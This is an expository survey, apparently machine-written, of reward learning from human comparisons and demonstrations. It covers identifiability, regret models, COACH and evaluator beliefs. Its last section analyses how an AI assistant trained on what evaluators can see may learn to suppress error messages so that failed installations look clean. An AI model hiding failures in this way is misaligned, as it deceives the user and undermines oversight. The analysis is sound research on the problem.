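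The tray has an expected return of 1.5, which beats the certain return of 1 from carrying the cups alone. If the returns are 0, 1 and 1.5 instead, the tray's expected return is 0.75 and the robot should carry the cups alone. An owner who never errs ranks the three endings identically in both cases, so her comparisons of those endings cannot show which plan is better. A noisy owner's comparisons can, because she picks the best ending over the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

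How much a perfect evaluator reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that her comparisons of segments always determine the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero, but never their scale. In one of their examples, she reveals nothing more, because the agent gets a positive reward on its first step and zero afterward, so any positive number fits. In another, the agent repeats either of two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice has the same return as doing the second once, so the evaluator's indifference determines the ratio of the two rewards. Comparisons of longer segments can therefore show how large one reward is relative to another. If a perfectly consistent owner refuses a drip on the carpet in exchange for three more shelved cups but accepts it for four, the penalty for a drip is between three and four times the reward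 for a shelved cup.

Gambles are another way to get magnitudes from an evaluator who makes no mistakes. A learner can offer the owner a choice between the middle ending for certain and a lottery that gives the best ending with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the returns are 0, 1 and 3, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If they are 0, 1 and 1.5, she is indifferent at p = 2/3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent preferences over lotteries determine a person's utilities up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to reward functions. Comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories leave the same ambiguities as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, and they also leave the scale undetermined. The lottery method requires the owner to weigh probabilities consistently, while the noisy-choice method requires her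 errors to follow one particular curve.

### What demonstrations hide

A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best in each state, so every reward function with the same best actions remains possible. She reveals even that only if she takes each optimal action some of the time. If she might leave some out, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

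A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one because, in the step-by-step model of demonstrations, the log-odds of one action against another give the difference between their Q* values. The learner still can't detect two kinds of change to the reward. One is potential shaping. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same.

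Suppose the owner steers the robot herself at the end of the evening. She can send it to its dock, which ends the episode with a return of 0, or have it carry one last cup first. The cup arrives safely 80% of the time. A safe cup is worth 1 to her and a spill −3, so carrying has an expected reward of 0.2, and with β = 1 she chooses it with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. The learner can recover the 0.2 from her choices, but not the separate rewards for a safe cup and a spill. A reward function that gives −0.5 for a safe cup and 3 for a spill explains her choices equally well, because the expected reward of carrying is still 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Learning this wrong reward function is harmless in this kitchen, since the robot can only cause a spill by taking the same gamble.

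| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | scale and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
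| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | at least shaping with equal potential at every start, scale, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | shaping with equal potential at every start; scale; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy demonstrator's policy | any shaping; redistribution between outcomes |
| Optimal demonstrator's policy | any change that keeps the same best actions |

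The rows differ a good deal, but most of these sources are enough to find a best policy in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because of cases like the tray.

### Scale, clip length and a new kitchen

These results assume that β is known. When it is unknown, the choices determine only the product of β and the reward. An owner with β = 2 and returns of 0, 1 and 3 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 1 and returns of 0, 2 and 6. The same policies are best for both, so a robot that only maximises return doesn't need to know β. The scale of the reward matters when the developer weighs it against something else, such as a penalty for moving a language model away from its starting point. Doubling the rewards changes the best trade-off in the same way as halving the penalty, so the developer has to choose the balance some other way.

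A β that varies between pairs causes more serious errors. If the owner finds the middle and best endings hard to compare, so that β is 0.5 for that pair and 1 for the worst and middle endings, the log-odds for the middle and best endings are 1 instead of 2, while those for the worst and middle endings are still 1. From these two pairs, a learner that assumed a constant β of 1 would infer returns of 0, 1 and 2, and would rate the tray and carrying the cups alone as equally good.

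Fully recovering rewards from segments also relied on comparing segments of different lengths, whereas people usually compare segments of the same length. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits to later work, but at a minimum, comparing equal-length segments can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

In a task that never ends, this constant is harmless because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount. It matters when the robot can end the episode. Suppose that once the cups are away, the robot can either dock or keep wandering around the kitchen, where it gets in the owner's way and earns −0.2 a step. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2 and docking is worth 0. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, wandering is worth 8, so the robot never docks. If we subtract 1 instead, the robot may dock before touching a cup.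 The owner's choices between equal-length clips from before docking fit all three reward functions equally well. Choices between clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, provided the owner judges each clip by its total reward and not its average.

People compare language-model responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ for each prompt. The constant does not affect which response to a prompt is best, but because of it, a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

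The most serious problem arises when the environment changes. If the robot moves to a kitchen with a slippery floor, where half the cups spill, the owner's true reward function makes carrying the last cup worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so the robot should dock. The rival reward function that fitted her demonstrations makes carrying worth 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 3 = 1.25. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalises the example. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any expected reward we choose for that action in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old data and assigns that value. This is because the old data impose one equation on the rewards of the outcomes and the chosen value imposes another, and the two equations can always be satisfied together when the probability distributions differ.

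The theorem covers demonstrations and any other data that one could compute from a Q-function. It doesn't cover comparisons of clips in which the owner sees the spill itself, though an owner with only a partial view faces further ambiguity. It also requires rewards that depend on the outcome of a step. Redistribution is impossible if the designer assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action, but that assumption may be false. Comparisons from one environment contain no information about steps that could not occur in it, so in a new environment the learned reward for those steps depends on how the learning algorithm generalises.

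### A finite number of answers

Recovering magnitudes from mistakes takes a lot of data when mistakes are rare. If two clips differ by 10 and β = 1, the owner picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. A learner with a thousand answers will probably see no mistakes, so it cannot distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20. Clips of intermediate quality make the estimate more precise. For two clips that differ by 6, a thousand direct comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.64. If the learner finds a clip halfway between them and uses 500 comparisons for each half of the gap, the standard error falls to 0.30.

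The comparisons therefore form a network, with a link between any two clips that the owner has compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that when every clip has its own score, the scores are identifiable up to a common constant only if this network is connected. If the owner compares kitchen clips only with each other and mopping clips only with each other, each group's scores have their own unknown constant, and the learner cannot tell whether the best kitchen clip beats the worst mopping clip.

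A second condition concerns the answers. A finite maximum-likelihood fit exists only if, however we divide the clips into two sets, each set contains a clip that has beaten one from the other. If a clip is never beaten, the condition fails and the clip's fitted score grows without limit, as the penalty for a drip did when clip A won all ten comparisons.

The network of comparisons can still be sparse. If people compare randomly chosen pairs from n clips, the estimated scores all approach the true ones as n grows, provided each pair has a probability of at least order (log n)/n of being compared. This is also roughly the rate at which a random network becomes connected. For 1,000 clips, (log n)/n is about 0.7%, or 3,500 of the 499,500 pairs, though the theory doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this rate.

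Reward networks compute scores from features shared across clips, so a comparison in the kitchen can also inform the score of a mopping clip. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend connectivity to this case. For any two candidate reward functions, they measure how much the candidates disagree about the score gaps in the pairs that people compared, and divide this by how much the candidates disagree over the responses that matter in use. The connectivity, λ, is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. When λ is small, two candidates can agree on almost all the training comparisons and still differ in use.

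When the reward is a weighted sum of features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Pukdee and colleagues relate this to a 2023 analysis of linear rewards by Zhu and colleagues. The eigenvalue measures coverage. In the robot's first ten comparisons, clips A and B each showed two cups, so every possible weight for a cup fitted the answers equally well and λ was zero. The comparisons with clip C, which showed three cups, provided the missing coverage.

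Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the estimated gaps is at most proportional to C/λ, where C is a term that shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. A pair keeps its correct order whenever the error in its gap is smaller than the gap, which they call the margin. Hence, for any threshold k,

share of pairs in the right order ≥ share of pairs with a margin of at least k − D × C/(k²λ),

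where D is a constant. Large margins and good coverage both help.

Simulations with 16 items showed the same pattern. Replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order widened the narrowest margins, and small neural networks then needed fewer comparisons to learn the order. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but raising connectivity improved it only when the margins were already wide enough.

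They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets of language-model comparisons, and tested them all on a held-out part of one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

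SHP beat the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its better coverage of the test questions. The evidence is thin because they compared only four datasets and took the test labels from another reward model instead of people. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having a quarter of the connectivity and a smaller margin.

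Accuracy here means getting the order of the options right, and the tray problem requires more than that. When two options differ widely in reward, people rarely choose the worse one, which makes the order easy to learn but the size of the gap harder to estimate. Decisions under chance depend on the size of the gap, so the bound on squared error is more relevant to them than the bound on accuracy.

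### Combining feedback and choosing under doubt

Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot, using both narrows down the reward function more than using either alone. A simple example is the last cup of the evening, where x is the reward for a safe cup and y is the reward for a spill. The demonstrations give 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, which has many solutions. Comparisons between a clip of a safe cup and an equally long clip of a spill give x − y = 4, which still holds if the same constant is added to both rewards. Together, the two equations give x = 1 and y = −3.

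Demonstrations in the slippery kitchen would work equally well, since they add the equation 0.5x + 0.5y = −1. In theory, changing the environment generally helps more than adding another kind of feedback, because most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward within a single environment. These results assume unlimited data, so they don't contradict Baur and colleagues' finding that a mixture of feedback can do worse than a single kind on a fixed budget.

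When no more feedback is available, the usual practice is to pick any reward function that fits the existing feedback and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a more careful rule. Each piece of feedback confines the true reward function to a set, and the intersection of these sets is the feasible set. The designer specifies a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad decision x is if r is the true reward function. The rule selects the decision whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. It also reports that largest loss, whereas the framework of Skalse and colleagues only determines whether the ambiguity is harmless.

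In one experiment, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object along a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible reward functions implied values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward function could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The interval also contains zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers.

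The Rob-ReL algorithm finds the two ends of such an interval by solving two convex optimisation problems. The number of samples and steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward function satisfies every constraint by some margin. Rob-ReL only addresses how much better one policy is than another, and other uses need other algorithms.

The robust choice depends on how the loss is defined. Suppose we know from the first kitchen only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, and that both rewards lie between −3 and 3. In the slippery kitchen, carrying the last cup could then be worth anything from −1 to 1.25. For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as the shortfall from the best policy. Carrying the cup risks a loss of 1 and docking risks a loss of 1.25, so the policy that minimises the worst-case loss carries the cup 56% of the time and docks otherwise.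 Maximising the worst-case return would instead mean always docking, which is what the owner wants.

The guarantee also requires the true reward function to lie in the feasible set. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so if the owner mistakenly picks the worse clip even once, the algorithm may discard her true reward function and report a worst-case loss that is too small.

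## Feedback as a judgement of decisions

The theorems of the previous section assume that people compare clips by their total reward. But an owner who watches her robot set off in the wrong direction will probably dislike the clip, even if nothing has gone wrong by the time it ends. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) propose that people judge how well the agent decided. Their human model keeps the exponential choice rule but replaces a clip's total reward with its regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available.

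### Two clips with the same return

Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally from then on. When every action has a certain outcome, and ignoring discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(first state) − (return of the segment + V*(last state)).

The first term is the most the robot could have earned from where the clip began. The bracket adds what it did earn to the most it can still earn afterwards, so the difference is the return that its actions wasted. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any other segment has a positive regret. The probability of each choice is then

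P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to a shelf five steps away, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows it taking two steps towards the shelf, and clip B shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so under the standard model the owner is equally likely to prefer either one. Clip A ends three steps from the shelf, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps from the shelf, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the regret model the owner prefers clip A with probability σ(4), or about 0.98.

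The two models can also favour different clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because it leaves out the crash, but the second has the lower regret. The models agree when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the values of their starting states cancel and no reward remains after either clip.

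When outcomes depend on chance, V* is the highest expected return. In the tray example, loading everything onto the tray had a higher expected return (1.5) than carrying the cups alone, so V* is 1.5 at the start.

| Clip | Return | Regret by the formula above | Regret with luck removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tray, successful | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Tray, failed | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

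The formula for certain outcomes gives the failed tray more regret than the cups, although loading the tray was the right decision. Knox and colleagues therefore correct each step for the difference between how it turned out and what the robot could expect when it acted. This leaves

regret = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ).

A* is the optimal advantage function. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one.

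With β = 1, an evaluator who judges by return prefers the cups to the failed tray 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the failed tray 62% of the time. A real owner might not prefer the failed tray. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the interface influence which they use. For people who judge by outcomes, they suggest the first formula, which still includes the effect of luck but accounts for where a clip starts and ends.

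### Why comparisons by regret reveal the best policies

Knox and colleagues call a human model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of equally long segments determine the set of optimal policies. They assume that the data contain every possible pair of segments of that length, and that the learner may choose any reward function and any discount factor. Under these assumptions, they prove that the regret model is identifiable.

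1. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function reproduces the evaluator's choice probabilities for every pair.
2. She picks the segment with less regret more than half the time, so the fitted and the true reward functions rank all segments in the same order.
3. No regret is below 0, and only segments made up of optimal actions reach 0. These segments therefore share the top of the ranking.
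4. Every optimal action appears in some top-ranked segment and no suboptimal action appears in any. The top of the ranking therefore shows which actions are optimal in each state, and this determines the optimal policies.

The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it works for an evaluator who never errs and for many kinds of noise besides logistic noise. But it establishes less than the strongest results of Skalse and colleagues, which recover the reward function itself. Potential shaping changes Q* and V* by the same amount in each state, so it leaves every regret unchanged. One can also compute regret from a Q-function, so their theorem about changed environments applies to it. If the robot moves to the kitchen with the slippery floor, even unlimited regret comparisons from the old kitchen may not determine whether it should carry the last cup.

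### Where summed reward falls short

For summed reward, Knox and colleagues prove that the corresponding claim fails in three contexts.

One is an evaluator who makes no mistakes. The tray example already showed why her ranking of outcomes is not enough under chance. A fixed clip length can cause the same problem even when outcomes are certain. Suppose the robot can drop a cup in the bin, which ends the episode in one step with a reward of −10, or carry it to the shelf in two steps. If each carrying step has a reward of −4, the shelf is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the bin is better, because the shelf totals −12. An error-free evaluator who compares single steps by reward gives the same answers in both cases. She rates the two carrying steps equal and prefers either of them to the bin.

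Logistic errors would distinguish these cases, since the log-odds against the bin are 6 in the first and 4 in the second. They would still not settle which plan is best in the second context, where episodes vary in length. As the choice between docking and wandering showed, adding a constant to the reward of every step can then change the best plan without affecting comparisons of equally long clips by reward, but it does change comparisons by regret. In the first case, dropping the cup has a regret of 2 and the first carrying step has none. Subtracting 3 from the reward of every step makes the bin the better plan, so the carrying step then has a regret of 1 and dropping the cup has none.

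The third context is single-step segments with an unknown discount factor. Suppose the robot can put a cup on the table for a reward of 1 now, or load it into a rack for a reward of 0 now and 1.5 at the next step. Loading is better if γ = 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 1.35, but worse if γ = 0.5. An evaluator who compares the two steps by reward prefers the table in both cases, while one who compares them by regret counts the later 1.5, so her preference depends on γ.

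These results do not contradict the finding that noisy comparisons by summed reward can reveal the whole reward function. Skalse and colleagues let the evaluator compare segments of every length, and assume logistic errors and a known discount factor. Knox and colleagues fix the segment length, and each of their counterexamples requires an evaluator who makes no errors, episodes of varying length or an unknown discount factor. Christiano and colleagues use episodes of fixed length, a common practice that Knox and colleagues suggest may be partly a response to the failures that occur without it.

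The weight this comparison deserves depends on how likely it is that people's errors take the form the models assume. Knox and colleagues call reliance on errors of one exact form an undesirable crutch. They also tested the models on finite data in 100 simulated delivery tasks, where each model learned from labels generated by that same model. The regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, with or without noise in the labels.

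### Advantages mistaken for rewards

If people do judge by regret, most reward learning has used the wrong human model, and its success needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ g over the steps of A − Σ g over the steps of B),

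and the usual algorithm fits g. When choices follow summed reward, g is the reward function. When they follow regret, the same program fits the optimal advantage function A*, and the designer then trains an agent on A* in the belief that it is the reward.

In the shelf example, the true reward is −1 for every step. A program that learns from an owner who judges by regret will instead find 0 for each step towards the shelf and −2 for each step away. A robot trained on these advantages still goes to the shelf. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so no policy can earn more than 0 from any state, and the policies that earn exactly 0 are the ones optimal under the true reward. The discount factor no longer matters, because the robot can't gain anything later by taking a worse action now.

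A* is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V* as the potential of each state. When outcomes are random, this holds in expectation. For a step towards the shelf from five steps away, the shaped reward is −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended this potential in 1999 because the best action in each state then has the highest immediate reward, which makes learning easy. In 100 simulated grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the fitted advantages than with the true reward. This training was unnecessary, though, because an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state already acts optimally.

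The mistake does more harm when the environment changes. If the owner moves the shelf to another wall, a reward of −1 per step still leads the robot to the shelf by the shortest route, but the old advantages penalise every step away from the shelf's old position.

Errors in the fit are another problem. Comparisons of equally long clips leave the level of g arbitrary, so the best action in a state may have a value above or below 0. Suppose every value is 1.1 too high. A step towards the shelf followed by a step back then earns 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and without discounting the robot can earn more by repeating these two steps forever than by delivering the cup. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will always try to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. An agent that picks the action with the highest value is unaffected by such a shift, because the shift changes every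 action's value by the same amount.

Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted function in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated labels that followed regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total of the best loop predicted which way did better. Adding clips that continue after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the best values closer to 0 but did not remove the error. Subtracting the highest value in each state would remove it, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policies if people were actually judging by summed reward.

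The same reasoning gives another interpretation of RLHF for language models. Developers usually treat each response in a conversation as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the fitted scores are rewards, since a clarifying question may contribute little but lead to a much better answer two turns later. If evaluators judge by regret, the question's score already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, and choosing the response with the highest score is correct for any γ. The program is the same under either interpretation, and which one is right depends on whether evaluators think about later turns.

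### A standard that moves as the robot learns

Regret compares an action with the best one available. A trainer may instead compare it with what the robot usually does, so she praises an action that improves on the robot's usual behaviour and later criticises the same action, once the robot usually does better.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009 for agents that learn while a person presses buttons for approval or disapproval. As Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent models the human's reward signal directly and needs no other reward. It learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Because the agent does not plan ahead, the person's signal has to reflect the action's long-term merit, which makes it closer to Q* than to an ordinary reward.

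In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on the same action changes with the learner's behaviour. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the passable route, which avoided those cells but was not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog behave badly gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8, those who had seen it behave passably gave −18.3, and those who had seen it behave well gave −10.8.

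This is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, since the judged step was identical, but weaker evidence for any exact formula. If people were judging only by improvement, those who had already seen the passable route twice should have been neutral about a third repetition, yet they gave it clearly negative scores.

The formula that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is the advantage of the current policy π,

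f = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s),

where both terms assume that the robot goes on behaving as it does now. Suppose leaving a cup on the table is worth 0, putting it on the lower shelf 1, and putting it on the upper shelf 3. If the robot always leaves cups on the table, a first placement on the lower shelf earns +1. Once it always uses the upper shelf, the same placement earns −2. Its regret is 2 throughout.

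Under this formula, praise also shrinks as the robot improves. When the robot uses the upper shelf half the time and the table the other half, another success on the shelf earns +1.5. When it uses the shelf 90% of the time, a success there earns only +0.3. Li and colleagues report that people in TAMER studies give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later, as the formula predicts, though tiredness would have the same effect.

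MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). A standard method of reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α × advantage × ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a step size. COACH puts the person's feedback in place of the advantage. If the feedback really equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also credits earlier actions. In practice the trainer can only estimate the policy by watching it, and her signal may be crude. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 or 1, which indicates the direction of a change but not its size.

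The choice between the two readings matters most when the trainer gives little praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and also trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The robot correctly stayed still when it saw both objects. They then rewarded it once for staying, and under TAMER it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying, which fell below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely. COACH also learned all five behaviours in a wider comparison, while TAMER failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would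 fare.

COACH trains a policy without producing a reward function. Recovering one from such feedback would require a record of how the robot was behaving when each signal arrived.

### What the robot will be able to do after training

Both standards can mislead when the trained agent will be better than the present one but still far from perfect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can drive to its destination along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If the evaluator prefers it because she expects perfect driving, but the trained driver swerves, the car learns to take the cliff road and goes over the edge.

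Their model replaces A* in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the evaluator expects the agent to follow after training. Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the risky one ends in +10 or −10 depending on how the agent drives. An evaluator who expects one failure in ten values the risky road at 8 and prefers it. If the trained agent fails six times in ten, the road is worth −2, and her wrong belief has led to a worse policy. If she were too pessimistic instead, she would steer a competent agent away from a road worth 8. The agent controls its own driving, but she cannot count on influencing it later, so for her its future mistakes are a risk like any other.

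Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one whose resulting labels lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs could produce. With unlimited, error-free labels and an agent capable of optimal behaviour, it is the belief that the agent will act optimally, and the model reduces to regret. They then bound the cost of a mistake. If the evaluator's Q-value for one action in one state is wrong by δ, the expected return of the trained policy falls by at most

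δ / (1 − γ).

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10. This bound covers even an agent that is in the troublesome state at every step. If the agent spends 5% of its discounted time in that state, a sharper version of the bound gives 0.5. The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free labels and a policy with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, one wrong belief could also change behaviour in other states.

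The idea was tested on a small grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent took random actions with some probability, and the simulated evaluators sometimes assumed the wrong probability. The entries are average returns after training.

| Randomness the evaluator assumed | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
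| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, though only narrowly where the actual probability was 0.3. Among incorrect beliefs, those closer to the truth did not always give better results. When the actual probability was 0.5, evaluators who assumed 0.1 did worse than those who assumed no randomness.

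Dandekar and colleagues also found, in a study with driving videos, that showing people competent or incompetent driving beforehand changed their preferences. They recommend telling evaluators about an agent's known limits and showing them its recent behaviour as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, because hiding the agent's failures would manipulate the evaluators.

### Knowing the optimum, and computing it

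To judge a clip by regret, an evaluator must know what the robot could have done instead and what it can still achieve afterwards, whereas judging by summed reward only requires her to assess what the clip shows. Suppose the short way to the shelf leads through a locked door that the evaluator thinks is open. She gives a low rating to a clip in which the robot takes the long way through the dining room. A learner whose model includes the lock calculates a regret of 0 for that clip, so it can explain her rating only as noise or as a dislike of having the robot in the dining room.

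Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weaker where people lack expertise, and compare it to the common assumption that demonstrators act almost optimally. They recruited people for a delivery task in which bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best action was not, and the regret model still predicted their choices better than summed reward did. The belief model relaxes the requirement, since the owner need not imagine optimal behaviour. But her labels then depend on what she expects, which the learner must also infer because she may never have stated it.

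Regret also takes a lot of computation. To find the probability of one click under summed reward, the learner adds up a few numbers. Under regret it needs V* and Q* for the candidate reward function, so it has to solve the whole planning problem again each time the candidate changes. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. Before learning begins, they collect a set of policies and record how much of each reward feature each policy is expected to accumulate from every state. Suppose one policy crosses the carpet, taking 5 seconds and covering 2 metres of it, while another goes round in 8 seconds. If a second has a reward of −1 and a metre of carpet −0.5, the policies are worth −6 and −8, so V* is approximately −6, the higher of the two. If the learner changes the carpet's reward to −2, they are worth −9 and −8, and the estimate becomes −8 without any new planning.

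The set of policies limits how accurate the estimate can be, and the method needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In the delivery task, it produced the policies from 70 randomly generated reward functions, and the reward had only six features. Even there, the loss fluctuated during training, and Knox and colleagues kept the best result instead of the last one. They expect faster methods to follow, as happened in learning from demonstrations, where early methods also had to solve a planning problem at every step.

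A designer can avoid computing A* from a reward function by fitting A* directly and letting the robot take the action with the highest advantage. Dandekar and colleagues trained their agents with a method of this kind, Contrastive Preference Learning. A designer who uses such a method has no reward function to reuse when the shelf moves.

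## Feedback based on what the evaluator can see

The models above assume that evaluators know what the agent did, whether they judge by summed reward or by regret, but often evaluators know only how it looked. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases with an evaluator who still follows the exponential choice rule but scores each option by what she thinks happened.

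### A clean log

Suppose the robot's owner also has a software assistant that installs programs on her laptop. She reads only the log, which normally records errors and nothing else. The assistant can also run a command with its error messages suppressed. A hidden failure is slightly worse for her than a visible one, because she won't discover it until she needs the program.

| What happens | Return | What she sees |
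|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 6 | a clean log |
| It fails and the error appears | −3 | an error |
| It fails and the error is suppressed | −4 | a clean log |

Lang and colleagues describe what she sees with an observation kernel, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Here the kernel is deterministic because each outcome produces exactly one log. Her belief model, B(ξ | o), gives the probability she assigns to each trajectory ξ after seeing observation o. These probabilities form a belief matrix B with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Suppose she assigns a probability of 4/5 to success after seeing a clean log.

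| | Works | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If G is the column of returns, the product B·G gives the return she expects from each log. A clean log is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4 to her, and an error is worth −3. Her choices follow

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))).

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a clean log to an error 99.9% of the time. If she could inspect the laptop itself, she would prefer a hidden failure to a visible one only 27% of the time.

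This is reward-rational choice with a new grounding, which maps each observation to a probability distribution over the trajectories the evaluator believes may have produced it. These beliefs can be any probabilities, accurate or not. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not calculate expected returns this way. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under it.

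### What standard training optimises

A standard learner assumes that the owner saw everything, so it treats the log-odds of her choices as differences in true return. Her actual choices depend on the logs. If O(ξ) is the log that trajectory ξ produces, the return function G̃ that the learner fits must satisfy

G̃(ξ) − G̃(ξ′) = (B·G)(O(ξ)) − (B·G)(O(ξ′)).

If we hold ξ′ fixed, G̃ must equal G_obs(ξ) = (B·G)(O(ξ)), up to an added constant. The learner therefore assigns 4 to a working installation, 4 to a hidden failure and −3 to a visible one. It would keep these values even with unlimited data, because they predict her choices perfectly. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the trajectories that a policy produces, instead of J, the average true return.

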